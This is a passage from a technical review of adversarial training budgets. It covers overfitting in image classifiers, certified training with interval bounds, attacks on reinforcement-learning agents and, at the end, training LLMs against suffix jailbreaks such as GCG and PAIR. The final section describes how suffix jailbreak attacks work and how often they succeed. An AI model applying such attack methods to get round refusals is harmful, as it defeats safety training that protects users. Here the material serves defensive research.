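|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.35 | 41.42 | 49.05 | 48.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.79 | 19.75 | 26.36 | 26.24 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 17.20 | 15.40 | 18.29 | 18.39 |

On CIFAR-10, the new labels cut the decline from 5.93 points to 0.25. They raised the best accuracy by 1.7 points, so early stopping would also have provided most of the benefit at the end of training.

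This is strong evidence that labels matter, but it doesn't show that the original ones were wrong. Soft labels also stop a network from becoming extremely confident, which could reduce overfitting even if every label were correct. Nobody can observe the true class probabilities of an attacked image, so Dong and colleagues estimate them with a network's predictions, which an attack is designed to change.

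*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, a 2021 study, deliberately added wrong labels to CIFAR-10. Accuracy on test images peaked before the network fitted the noisy training set, as expected under the label-noise explanation. Without added noise, robust test accuracy still fell after a certain epoch. That decline is consistent with hidden label noise but could have other causes.

### Features that several classes share

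Wei and colleagues offer a different reason why soft labels help. Cars and trucks both have wheels, so wheels help separate them from animals but also raise the network's score for the wrong vehicle. Early in training, the network lowers its loss by using such shared features. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying on features that only one class has. Robust test accuracy then falls, because the shared features would still have helped on new images.

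To measure this, they calculated how much each internal feature contributed to the correct class's score on attacked test images, averaged the contributions within each class, and compared the averages between classes. If two classes have similar averages, the network relies on the same features for both. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, this similarity rose until the most robust checkpoint, at epoch 108 of 200, and then fell as the network overfitted. Training with soft labels from another network largely prevented the fall.

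They also prove, in a simplified model of the data, that a larger budget makes training more likely to discard shared features. This would explain why overfitting grows with ε, without assuming that any labels are wrong. But soft labels fix the problem under both explanations, so Dong and colleagues' relabelling experiment can't distinguish between them. A better test would preserve the shared features and leave the labels unchanged.

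### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can fail much faster. Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Overfitting or Underfitting?*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM. Its accuracy under twenty-step PGD fell from 44.36% after epoch 20 to 0% after epoch 21. Rice and colleagues treat this as separate from robust overfitting, which is slower and also affects multi-step training.

During the collapse, the training attack stops working. Li and colleagues took the FGSM perturbations from each epoch and tested them on a separately trained robust network. The perturbations grew stronger at first, but at epoch 21 they became no more harmful than random noise. In *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*, Gui, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found that attacks could even help the network. After a collapse, many of the clean images that the network misclassified became correctly classified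 once FGSM had altered them.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse batch by batch, again with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Within 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The similarity between the directions of the FGSM and PGD perturbations fell from 0.82 before the collapse to 0 after it. Accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%, so that test did not detect the collapse.

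Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from this average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. The training loss therefore gives almost no sign of the collapse, and gradient descent on that loss would do little to reverse it. However, averaging weights often lowers the loss, so the comparison may hide a small reduction in loss that helped drive the collapse.

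The fixed size of the attack seems to contribute, because the network can learn to resist only perturbations of that size. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting. Their method, SORA, draws a random step size for each pixel and lowers the maximum step when the gradient changes direction between the start and end of the attack. This change is also an early warning, since in their FGSM run it began about 50 batches before PGD accuracy visibly separated from FGSM accuracy. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, published in 2026, similarly attributes catastrophic overfitting to the narrow range of directions that FGSM explores.

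*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports that in both catastrophic and robust overfitting, the network suddenly becomes very confident about certain training images. Discouraging this reduced both kinds of overfitting, so they may share a cause even though they differ in speed and in how well the training attack works.

### Whether weak attacks also explain the slower decline

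Li and colleagues go further and argue that weak training attacks are the main cause of the slower decline as well. They define the perturbation-strength gap as the loss that the training attack fails to find:

$$\mathcal G(\theta)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-L(\theta,x+\delta_{\text{train}},y).$$

The training loss equals the worst-case loss minus this gap, so gradient descent can lower it either by making the network more robust or by changing the network so that the attack falls further short of the worst case. Both kinds of reduction count equally in the training objective.

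The true maximum is unknown, so Li and colleagues approximated it with a stronger attack. For training with FGSM, the gap to ten-step PGD was small until epoch 21 and then rose sharply. For training with five-step PGD, the gap to twenty-step PGD grew steadily. A network trained with ten steps fell from 47.43% at epoch 30 to 31.71% at epoch 200, a much smaller drop than the FGSM network's. They argue that training with better attacks shouldn't reduce the drop so much if overfitting were the cause.

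The comparison is less convincing if the FGSM collapse is a separate phenomenon, as Rice and colleagues argue. The gap could also be growing without being large enough to explain the decline. The missing measurement is accuracy on the *training* images under a much stronger attack. If that accuracy stays high while test accuracy falls, the network has learned to resist strong attacks on those images and is overfitting. Dong and colleagues' results with fixed images also show that overfitting can occur without any attack during training. Three of the four people who wrote the weak-attack paper also wrote that later one.

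Li and colleagues' own method, APART, learns the attack's starting point and step sizes during training and also perturbs the network's internal layers. On the same network, it reached 49.30% accuracy under twenty-step PGD, compared with 47.43% for ten-step PGD training, in less than a quarter of the time. This shows that a better attack can help, but some of the gain may come from the internal perturbations, and the paper doesn't test APART with AutoAttack.

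### Why a smaller budget can help where a weaker solver hurts

Reducing ε and reducing the number of attack steps both make training attacks milder, but they can have opposite effects on the strength gap. FGSM exactly maximises a linear approximation of the loss over the permitted region. Suppose that curvature makes the true loss differ from this approximation by at most βε²/2 anywhere in the region. The loss FGSM reaches is then at most βε²/2 below the approximation's maximum, and the true maximum is at most βε²/2 above it, so the gap is at most βε². If the curvature stays the same, halving the budget from 8/255 to 4/255 reduces this limit to a quarter of its previous value.

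A smaller budget therefore makes a single attack step more accurate, so the network trains on perturbations that are smaller but close to the worst the budget allows. Replacing ten-step PGD with FGSM at 8/255 keeps the permitted region the same size but leaves parts of it unexplored, and the network can become vulnerable there without any increase in its training loss. This fits the findings of Kireev and colleagues, who needed PGD only at 8/255.

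A smaller budget should also reduce the extra gradient term, the label distortion and the measured overfitting described above, because all three tend to grow with ε. Weakening the solver leaves the permitted region unchanged, so it reduces these problems only to the extent that the attacks stop short of the region's edge.

Weaker solvers are not always harmful. Starting with FGSM did no damage in Wang, Ma and colleagues' test, probably because training switched to PGD before the weakness could become permanent. The danger is greatest when training uses one attack with the same weakness throughout.

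### Predictions for warm-up and for smaller budgets

A warm-up removes large attacks only from the start of training, while a permanently smaller budget removes them throughout. Which of these should help depends on why large budgets cause trouble.

| Explanation | Warm-up to the full budget | Permanently smaller budget |
|---|---|---|
| Small gradients at the start | Helps, mostly at budgets where training would stall | Helps, but more than necessary |
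| Sharp loss at the full budget | Helps only if it leads to a flatter region | Helps |
| Hard images, poor labels or lost shared features | Delays overfitting at most | Reduces overfitting |
| Weak single-step attacks | May only postpone a collapse | Helps by making the step more accurate |

"Helps" here means that the problem shrinks, which isn't the same as a gain in robust accuracy at the original test budget.

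The slow-start explanation is best supported where a constant budget makes training fail, as in Ding and colleagues' runs at 24/255 and in fine-tuning ordinary pretrained networks on difficult tasks. The argument that strong early attacks mix the classes together also implies that starting with weaker attacks should help in these cases.

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, training starts well without a warm-up, so under this explanation a warm-up should help little, which is consistent with Pang and colleagues' results. The small gain that Liu and colleagues found with their schedules could come from delayed overfitting.

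A permanently smaller budget is better only if overfitting does more harm than leaving out large attacks. The image sweeps suggest that it doesn't for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, but it might when data is very scarce and the attack targets the useful features directly, as in the linear proofs of Clarysse and colleagues. One could test this directly by training one network at 4/255, one at 8/255 and one with a warm-up to 8/255, then attacking both training and test images at 8/255 after every epoch with the same strong attack.

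## Evidence from certified training, reinforcement learning and language models

Researchers also use rising, reduced and adapted budgets outside ordinary adversarial training of image and video classifiers. Certified training needs a slow rise in ε, and it can gain accuracy by computing bounds over only a small part of the permitted region. Both effects come largely from loose bounds, a problem that PGD training doesn't have. In reinforcement learning, the budget has to be small enough that the agent still gets some reward to learn from. For language models, the budget can be the length of an added piece of text. Training on short attacks gives some protection against much longer ones, though training on longer attacks generally protects better.

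### Bounds that replace attacks

PGD can miss the worst perturbation, so certified training instead minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the model gives the right label under every permitted perturbation. It can't exceed the true robust accuracy.

The simplest bound comes from interval bound propagation, or IBP. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, showed that it could train fairly large networks. IBP replaces each pixel value with an interval from ε below it to ε above it, then calculates an interval for every neuron in turn. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints μ and half-widths r, a layer with weights W and biases b produces

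$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Most of these networks use ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative, so IBP then replaces any negative endpoint with zero.

A network with two neurons shows where the bound becomes loose. Suppose the input is a single number, x = 1. The first neuron outputs x and the second outputs x − 0.5. The margin is the first output minus the second, and a positive margin means the right class. The margin equals 0.5 whenever x is at least 0.5, so no attack with a budget below 0.5 can change it.

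| ε | First neuron | Second neuron | Margin according to IBP | True margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.1 to 0.9 | −0.3 to 1.3 | 0.5 |

IBP subtracts the second neuron's highest value from the first neuron's lowest, although no single x produces both, so at 0.4 it can't prove that this perfectly robust network is robust.

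Interval bound propagation (IBP) is exact for a single linear layer, where it gives the same weight penalty as adversarial training of a linear model. With more layers, it also penalises the network for combinations of values that can't occur together.

### Why IBP needs a slowly rising budget

The looseness builds up from layer to layer. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, found that most linear and convolutional layers widen the intervals by a factor of 10 to 100. If, for example, each layer widened them tenfold and the ReLU units after it halved them, an interval of ±8/255 would grow to about ±98 after five such layers. A loss computed from such wide intervals carries almost no information about how the network classifies images. Training can lower this loss by shrinking the weights, but that may also destroy useful information.

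Gowal and colleagues therefore start with ε = 0, where the intervals have no width and the IBP loss equals the ordinary loss. They then raise ε slowly to its target, which lets the network keep its intervals narrow as it learns. Their objective also includes the ordinary loss:

$$L=\kappa\,L_{\text{clean}}+(1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

The weight κ starts at 1 and typically ends at 1/2. They say the gradual rise in ε is necessary, and an experiment that removed individual parts of their method supported this.

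In a toy network with two inputs, the bounds from interval bound propagation (IBP) were very loose at first and tightened during training. The trained image networks also ended up with fairly tight bounds. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP alone failed to certify 68.44% of the test images, and an exact solver reduced that share only to 67.96%. The difference was larger at 2/255, with 55.88% for IBP and 49.98% for the solver.

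The original method raised ε over hundreds of epochs. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) report in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that Shi and colleagues (2021) shortened this rise and improved the results by adding normalisation layers, initial weights designed for IBP and a regulariser. This fits the idea that the slow rise mainly gives the intervals time to narrow.

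PGD training avoids this problem because it computes the loss on an actual attacked image, not on a combination of values that may be impossible. That may be why warm-up is essential for IBP but did not improve robustness when Pang and colleagues tried it with PGD at 8/255. So the success of a rising budget in certified training is weak evidence for using one in ordinary adversarial training.

The best final budget is a separate question, and the IBP results on it agree better with the image sweeps. Gowal and colleagues trained MNIST models at budgets of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The table shows which training budget produced their main result at each test budget.

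| Test budget | Training budget | Clean error (%) | Certified error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.06 | 2.23 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.66 | 4.48 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.66 | 8.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.66 | 14.88 |

Certified error is the share of images without a proof of robustness. The main result used a training budget larger than the test budget wherever one was available. The PGD-trained models in the same comparison did too, but those trained with another certified method, from Wong and colleagues, used matched budgets. The researchers picked the best training budget for each test budget after seeing the results, which may make all three methods look slightly better than they are. For CIFAR-10, they used only matched budgets.

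### A small box inside the full budget

Larger budgets make IBP's intervals looser, so it might help to compute them over a smaller region. Müller and colleagues do this in a method called SABR, for "small adversarial bounding regions":

1. Run PGD with the full budget ε to find a damaging perturbation.
2. Place a box of radius λε around it, where λ is between 0 and 1.
3. Shift the box, if necessary, so that it lies entirely within the full budget.
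4. Apply IBP to the box and adjust the weights to lower the resulting loss.

Suppose the budget is 8 and λ is 0.1, so the box has a radius of 0.8. If PGD changed a pixel by +8, the centre of the box moves back to +7.2, and the box covers changes from +6.4 to +8. With λ = 1, the method is ordinary IBP, and as λ approaches zero it becomes PGD training.

With a small box, PGD still searches the whole permitted region and the network still trains on perturbations near its edge, so the attack budget stays the same. In the two-neuron example with ε = 0.4, IBP gives a lower bound on the margin of −0.3 over the full region and 0.42 over a box of radius 0.04. The second bound is much closer to the true margin of 0.5.

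However, a worse perturbation may lie outside the box, so the SABR loss no longer bounds the worst-case loss. Müller and colleagues therefore certify the finished network over the full budget with MN-BaB, a slower but more precise verifier. It tracks relationships between neurons and splits difficult cases into simpler ones.

Shrinking the box reduces the looseness more than proportionally. A ReLU unit whose input is −1 outputs zero everywhere in a box that changes its input by at most 0.5, so it adds no width. If the box changes its input by up to 1.5, the output ranges from 0 to 0.5. The paper proves that the average output width of ReLU units grows faster than the input width when negative inputs are more common than positive inputs of the same size. In trained networks, most units were switched off.

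The next table compares SABR with published IBP results, in percent.

| Dataset | Budget | Clean, IBP | Clean, SABR | Certified, IBP | Certified, SABR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.84 | 99.23 | 97.95 | 98.22 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 97.67 | 98.75 | 93.10 | 93.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 66.84 | 79.24 | 52.85 | 62.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 48.94 | 52.38 | 34.97 | 35.13 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 25.92 | 28.85 | 17.87 | 20.46 |

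SABR gained 10 points of certified accuracy over IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 but only 0.2 points at 8/255. The IBP figures come from earlier work, so tuning or the verifier may explain some of the differences. SORTNET, a network designed to limit how fast its outputs can change as its input changes, did better than SABR at 8/255, with 40.39% certified accuracy.

Varying λ in otherwise similar runs is a better test of the effect of box size. As λ fell from 1, clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD rose. Certified accuracy rose and then fell when measured with MN-BaB, but dropped quickly when measured with IBP. A very small box thus gives a network that withstands attacks but is hard to verify.

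Müller and colleagues found that IBP couldn't determine whether 65.5% of the ReLU units in a PGD-trained network would be on or off across the full 2/255 budget, compared with 3.7% after SABR training and 1.2% after IBP training. Each undecided unit can force the verifier to consider another case, which suggests why certified training needs some pressure to keep the intervals narrow. Training only to withstand attacks doesn't need this pressure.

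### Tuning and current methods

Certified methods can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so comparing a single result from each can give a misleading ranking. Kaulen and colleagues instead searched for each method's best trade-offs, where neither accuracy can improve without lowering the other. The search often found better settings than the published ones, which suggests poor tuning in earlier papers. It also showed that recent progress was much smaller than those papers implied, especially at larger budgets.

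SABR generally did best where clean accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP gave better certified accuracy. MTL-IBP uses a weighted average of the IBP loss over the full box and the loss on a PGD attack. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) likewise describes the leading methods as combinations of adversarial training and IBP. Shrinking the box is thus one of several ways to reduce the excessive penalty from loose bounds.

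Kaulen and colleagues also let their search scale up the training budget and choose the PGD budget separately. One training run can therefore use one budget for the bound, another for the attack and, in SABR, a box smaller than both. A claim that "smaller is better" in certified training could refer to any of the three.

### Attacks that leave some reward within reach

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high return, the total reward it collects over time. An attack can distort what the agent observes or change how its surroundings respond to its actions. One bad action can leave the agent in a worse position for every later action, whereas a classifier's mistake on one image doesn't affect the next. A strong enough attack can remove any chance of reward, leaving the agent nothing to learn from.

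*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. An agent can recover from badly distorted observations on open ground, but the same distortion on the bridge can make crossing nearly impossible, however long the agent trains. If there is no other route, the attack has to be weaker on the bridge.

Their method limits the attack according to the return that the agent can still achieve. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. An attack is α-reward-preserving if

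$$Q_{\text{attack}}(s,a)\ge Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\left[Q_{\text{clean}}(s,a)-Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\right].$$

Here Q_clean is the value without an attack, and Q_worst is the value under the most damaging attack that the maximum budget allows. If Q_clean is 100, Q_worst is 20 and α is 0.6, the agent must still be able to achieve a return of at least 68 under the attack. A lower α permits stronger attacks.

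The value of α also affects how cautious the best behaviour is. When the attack pushes the achievable return down to its limit, the best action changes only if the gain in the worst case exceeds α/(1 − α) times the loss without an attack. With α = 0.6, giving up 10 points of return without an attack is worthwhile only if it adds more than 15 points in the worst case. In a small grid world, an agent planning for unrestricted worst-case attacks avoided the path to the goal, but the agent reached the goal when α was 0.3.

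In a larger problem, nobody knows these values exactly, so Schott and colleagues train a separate network to predict the return for attacks of different sizes, using a slowly updated copy of the agent in place of the best possible agent. At each step, their algorithm finds the largest of 40 attack sizes whose predicted return satisfies the limit on lost return. It then draws the actual size from an exponential distribution that has a 1% chance of exceeding that value. The limit is therefore approximate, and an attack can exceed it.

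### Adapted budgets against constant ones

Schott and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They first trained an agent without attacks for 20 million steps, then continued for 30 million with distorted observations. Some agents faced a constant attack size, some a size drawn uniformly at random, and some the adapted attack. They ran the training three times for each setting.

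Agents trained against attacks of a constant size did well against that size but lost much of their robustness when the test attack was considerably smaller or larger. Training with random sizes gave more even protection. Training with the adapted attack (α = 0.6) produced higher returns than training with random sizes, both without an attack and at every test size in the main comparison. In further tests that included two other types of attack, baselines suited to a particular attack size sometimes did slightly better than the adapted agent.

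The constant-budget agents failed against smaller attacks, and Kurakin and colleagues saw a similar failure in image models trained with single-step attacks. The form of the attack may also explain the failure here. The main attack takes one gradient step and always moves the observation by exactly the chosen distance, so a constant-budget agent sees distortions of only one size during training.

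The adapted runs also differed in how often they used weak attacks. An exponential distribution that exceeds its limit 1% of the time has a mean of about 22% of that limit. In the best runs, the limit was at most 0.3, so the average attack size was at most about 0.065, compared with 0.15 for a uniform draw from 0 to 0.3. The advantage could come from using many weak attacks and a few strong ones, whether or not their size depends on the agent's situation. Using one exponential distribution of this kind in every situation would test this.

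The tuning may also have favoured the new method, because the researchers searched over α and two size limits for it but only over the attack size for the baselines. HalfCheetah runs on flat ground, with no equivalent of the narrow bridge, and the experiment didn't include attacks on the robot's dynamics. The experiment therefore supports varying the attack size but only weakly tests the reason for adapting it to each state.

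### A drone curriculum that also aligns prediction errors

In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) trained a simulated drone to avoid moving obstacles. They started from a policy that already had some robustness and distorted its observations with gradient-based attacks, increasing the attack strength in stages.

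At each stage, they also kept the distribution of the agent's temporal-difference errors similar to that of the previous stage, which is meant to stop the agent from forgetting what it has learned. A temporal-difference error is the gap between the return the agent predicted and a new estimate based on the reward it just received and its prediction for the next state.

In tests, the drone received false satellite-navigation signals, which were not part of its training. When the false signal was fixed, the drone completed 99% to 100% of its missions, compared with 20% to 24% for the best robust baseline. When the signal changed over time to lure it towards obstacles, the drone earned the highest reward and needed up to about 22% fewer steps than the best robust baseline.

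This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rising attack strength, because the method also aligns the prediction errors. Applying the same alignment at a constant attack strength would separate the two effects. The robust baselines were also weak in this setting, completing fewer missions under the fixed signal than an agent trained without protection. Because the test used a different kind of attack, the result is mainly evidence about transfer to unfamiliar attacks, not about which training budget is best for a known test budget.

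### Short training attacks for language models

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets around the refusal. In a suffix attack, an algorithm searches for a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) that makes a harmful answer more likely when added to the end of the request. The suffix's length serves as a budget. A longer suffix gives the attacker more choices but takes more computation to find.

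Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that the training length can grow with the square root of the test length. If M_train and M_test are the two lengths, the important ratio is

$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}.$$

For example, if the test length increases from 25 to 100 tokens, the training length must double to keep the ratio the same. The relation only describes how the two lengths grow together, so it doesn't mean that training on ten tokens is enough to stop a 100-token suffix.

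The proof concerns a much simpler model, a one-layer transformer with linear attention. Its prompt contains N solved examples of a linear regression problem, and it has to predict the answer to a new one. The attacker adds M more examples and may move each one's input by at most ε in ℓ2 distance. With d as the number of values in each input, the squared error under attack is at most of the order of

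$$d+\frac{d^2}{N}+N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}.$$

The last fraction is the fourth power of the ratio above, so keeping the ratio constant keeps this part of the bound constant. The result assumes Gaussian data, particular starting weights and unlimited training time. It also assumes that neither suffix is much longer than the original prompt and that ε grows in proportion to √d. Training minimises an upper bound on the attacked loss, and this bound is easier to analyse than the loss itself.

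Longer training attacks shrink the last term of the formula. For a test attack of length 100, raising the training length from 10 to 100 cuts that term by a factor of 10,000. The bound supports the claim that the training length can grow more slowly than the test length, but not that short attacks protect as well as long ones. It is also only an upper limit, so the actual error may depend on the two lengths differently.

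### Tests on five language models

Fu and colleagues trained five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The training suffixes were 5 to 50 tokens long, and the test suffixes were 5 to 120. They generated all the training attacks with GCG, a gradient-guided method, and also trained on ordinary requests to keep the models useful. The test set had 100 harmful requests, and another language model judged whether each attack had succeeded.

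When the test also used GCG, the attack's success rate rose with the square-root ratio in all five models, with correlations above 0.7. Results with four other suffix attacks were mixed, and for Llama-3-8B none of the four correlations was statistically significant. In some cases, the trained models resisted nearly every attack, so there was little variation in success rates to correlate with the ratio.

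These correlations don't establish the square root, because success rates that rise with test length and fall with training length would also correlate with many other ratios of the two, including test length divided by training length. A stronger test would compare how well different exponents predict the success rate.

Regardless of the exact exponent, training with 20-token suffixes cut the attack success rate by at least 30% in every setting, including tests with 120-token suffixes. Training the Vicuna model this way took 13.8 hours, compared with 20.4 hours with 50-token suffixes. Longer training suffixes tended to lower the success rate further, so the main benefit of short ones is saving computation. Likewise, in the CIFAR-10 sweeps, a smaller training budget gave some protection against larger attacks, but less than a training budget that matched the attack.

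The pattern was different for PAIR, an attack that uses another language model to write the prompt and doesn't rely on a suffix. The table gives its success rate in percent for each training length. A length of 0 means no adversarial training.

| Model | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84 | 53 | 48 | 42 | 50 | 44 | 55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71 | 20 | 17 | 25 | 19 | 24 | 26 |

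Both models did worse against PAIR after training with 50-token suffixes than with 10-token ones. With 100 test requests, several of these differences could be due to chance, and the rates don't change steadily with length. Suffix length isn't a budget for PAIR, so there is little reason to expect longer training suffixes to keep helping against it.
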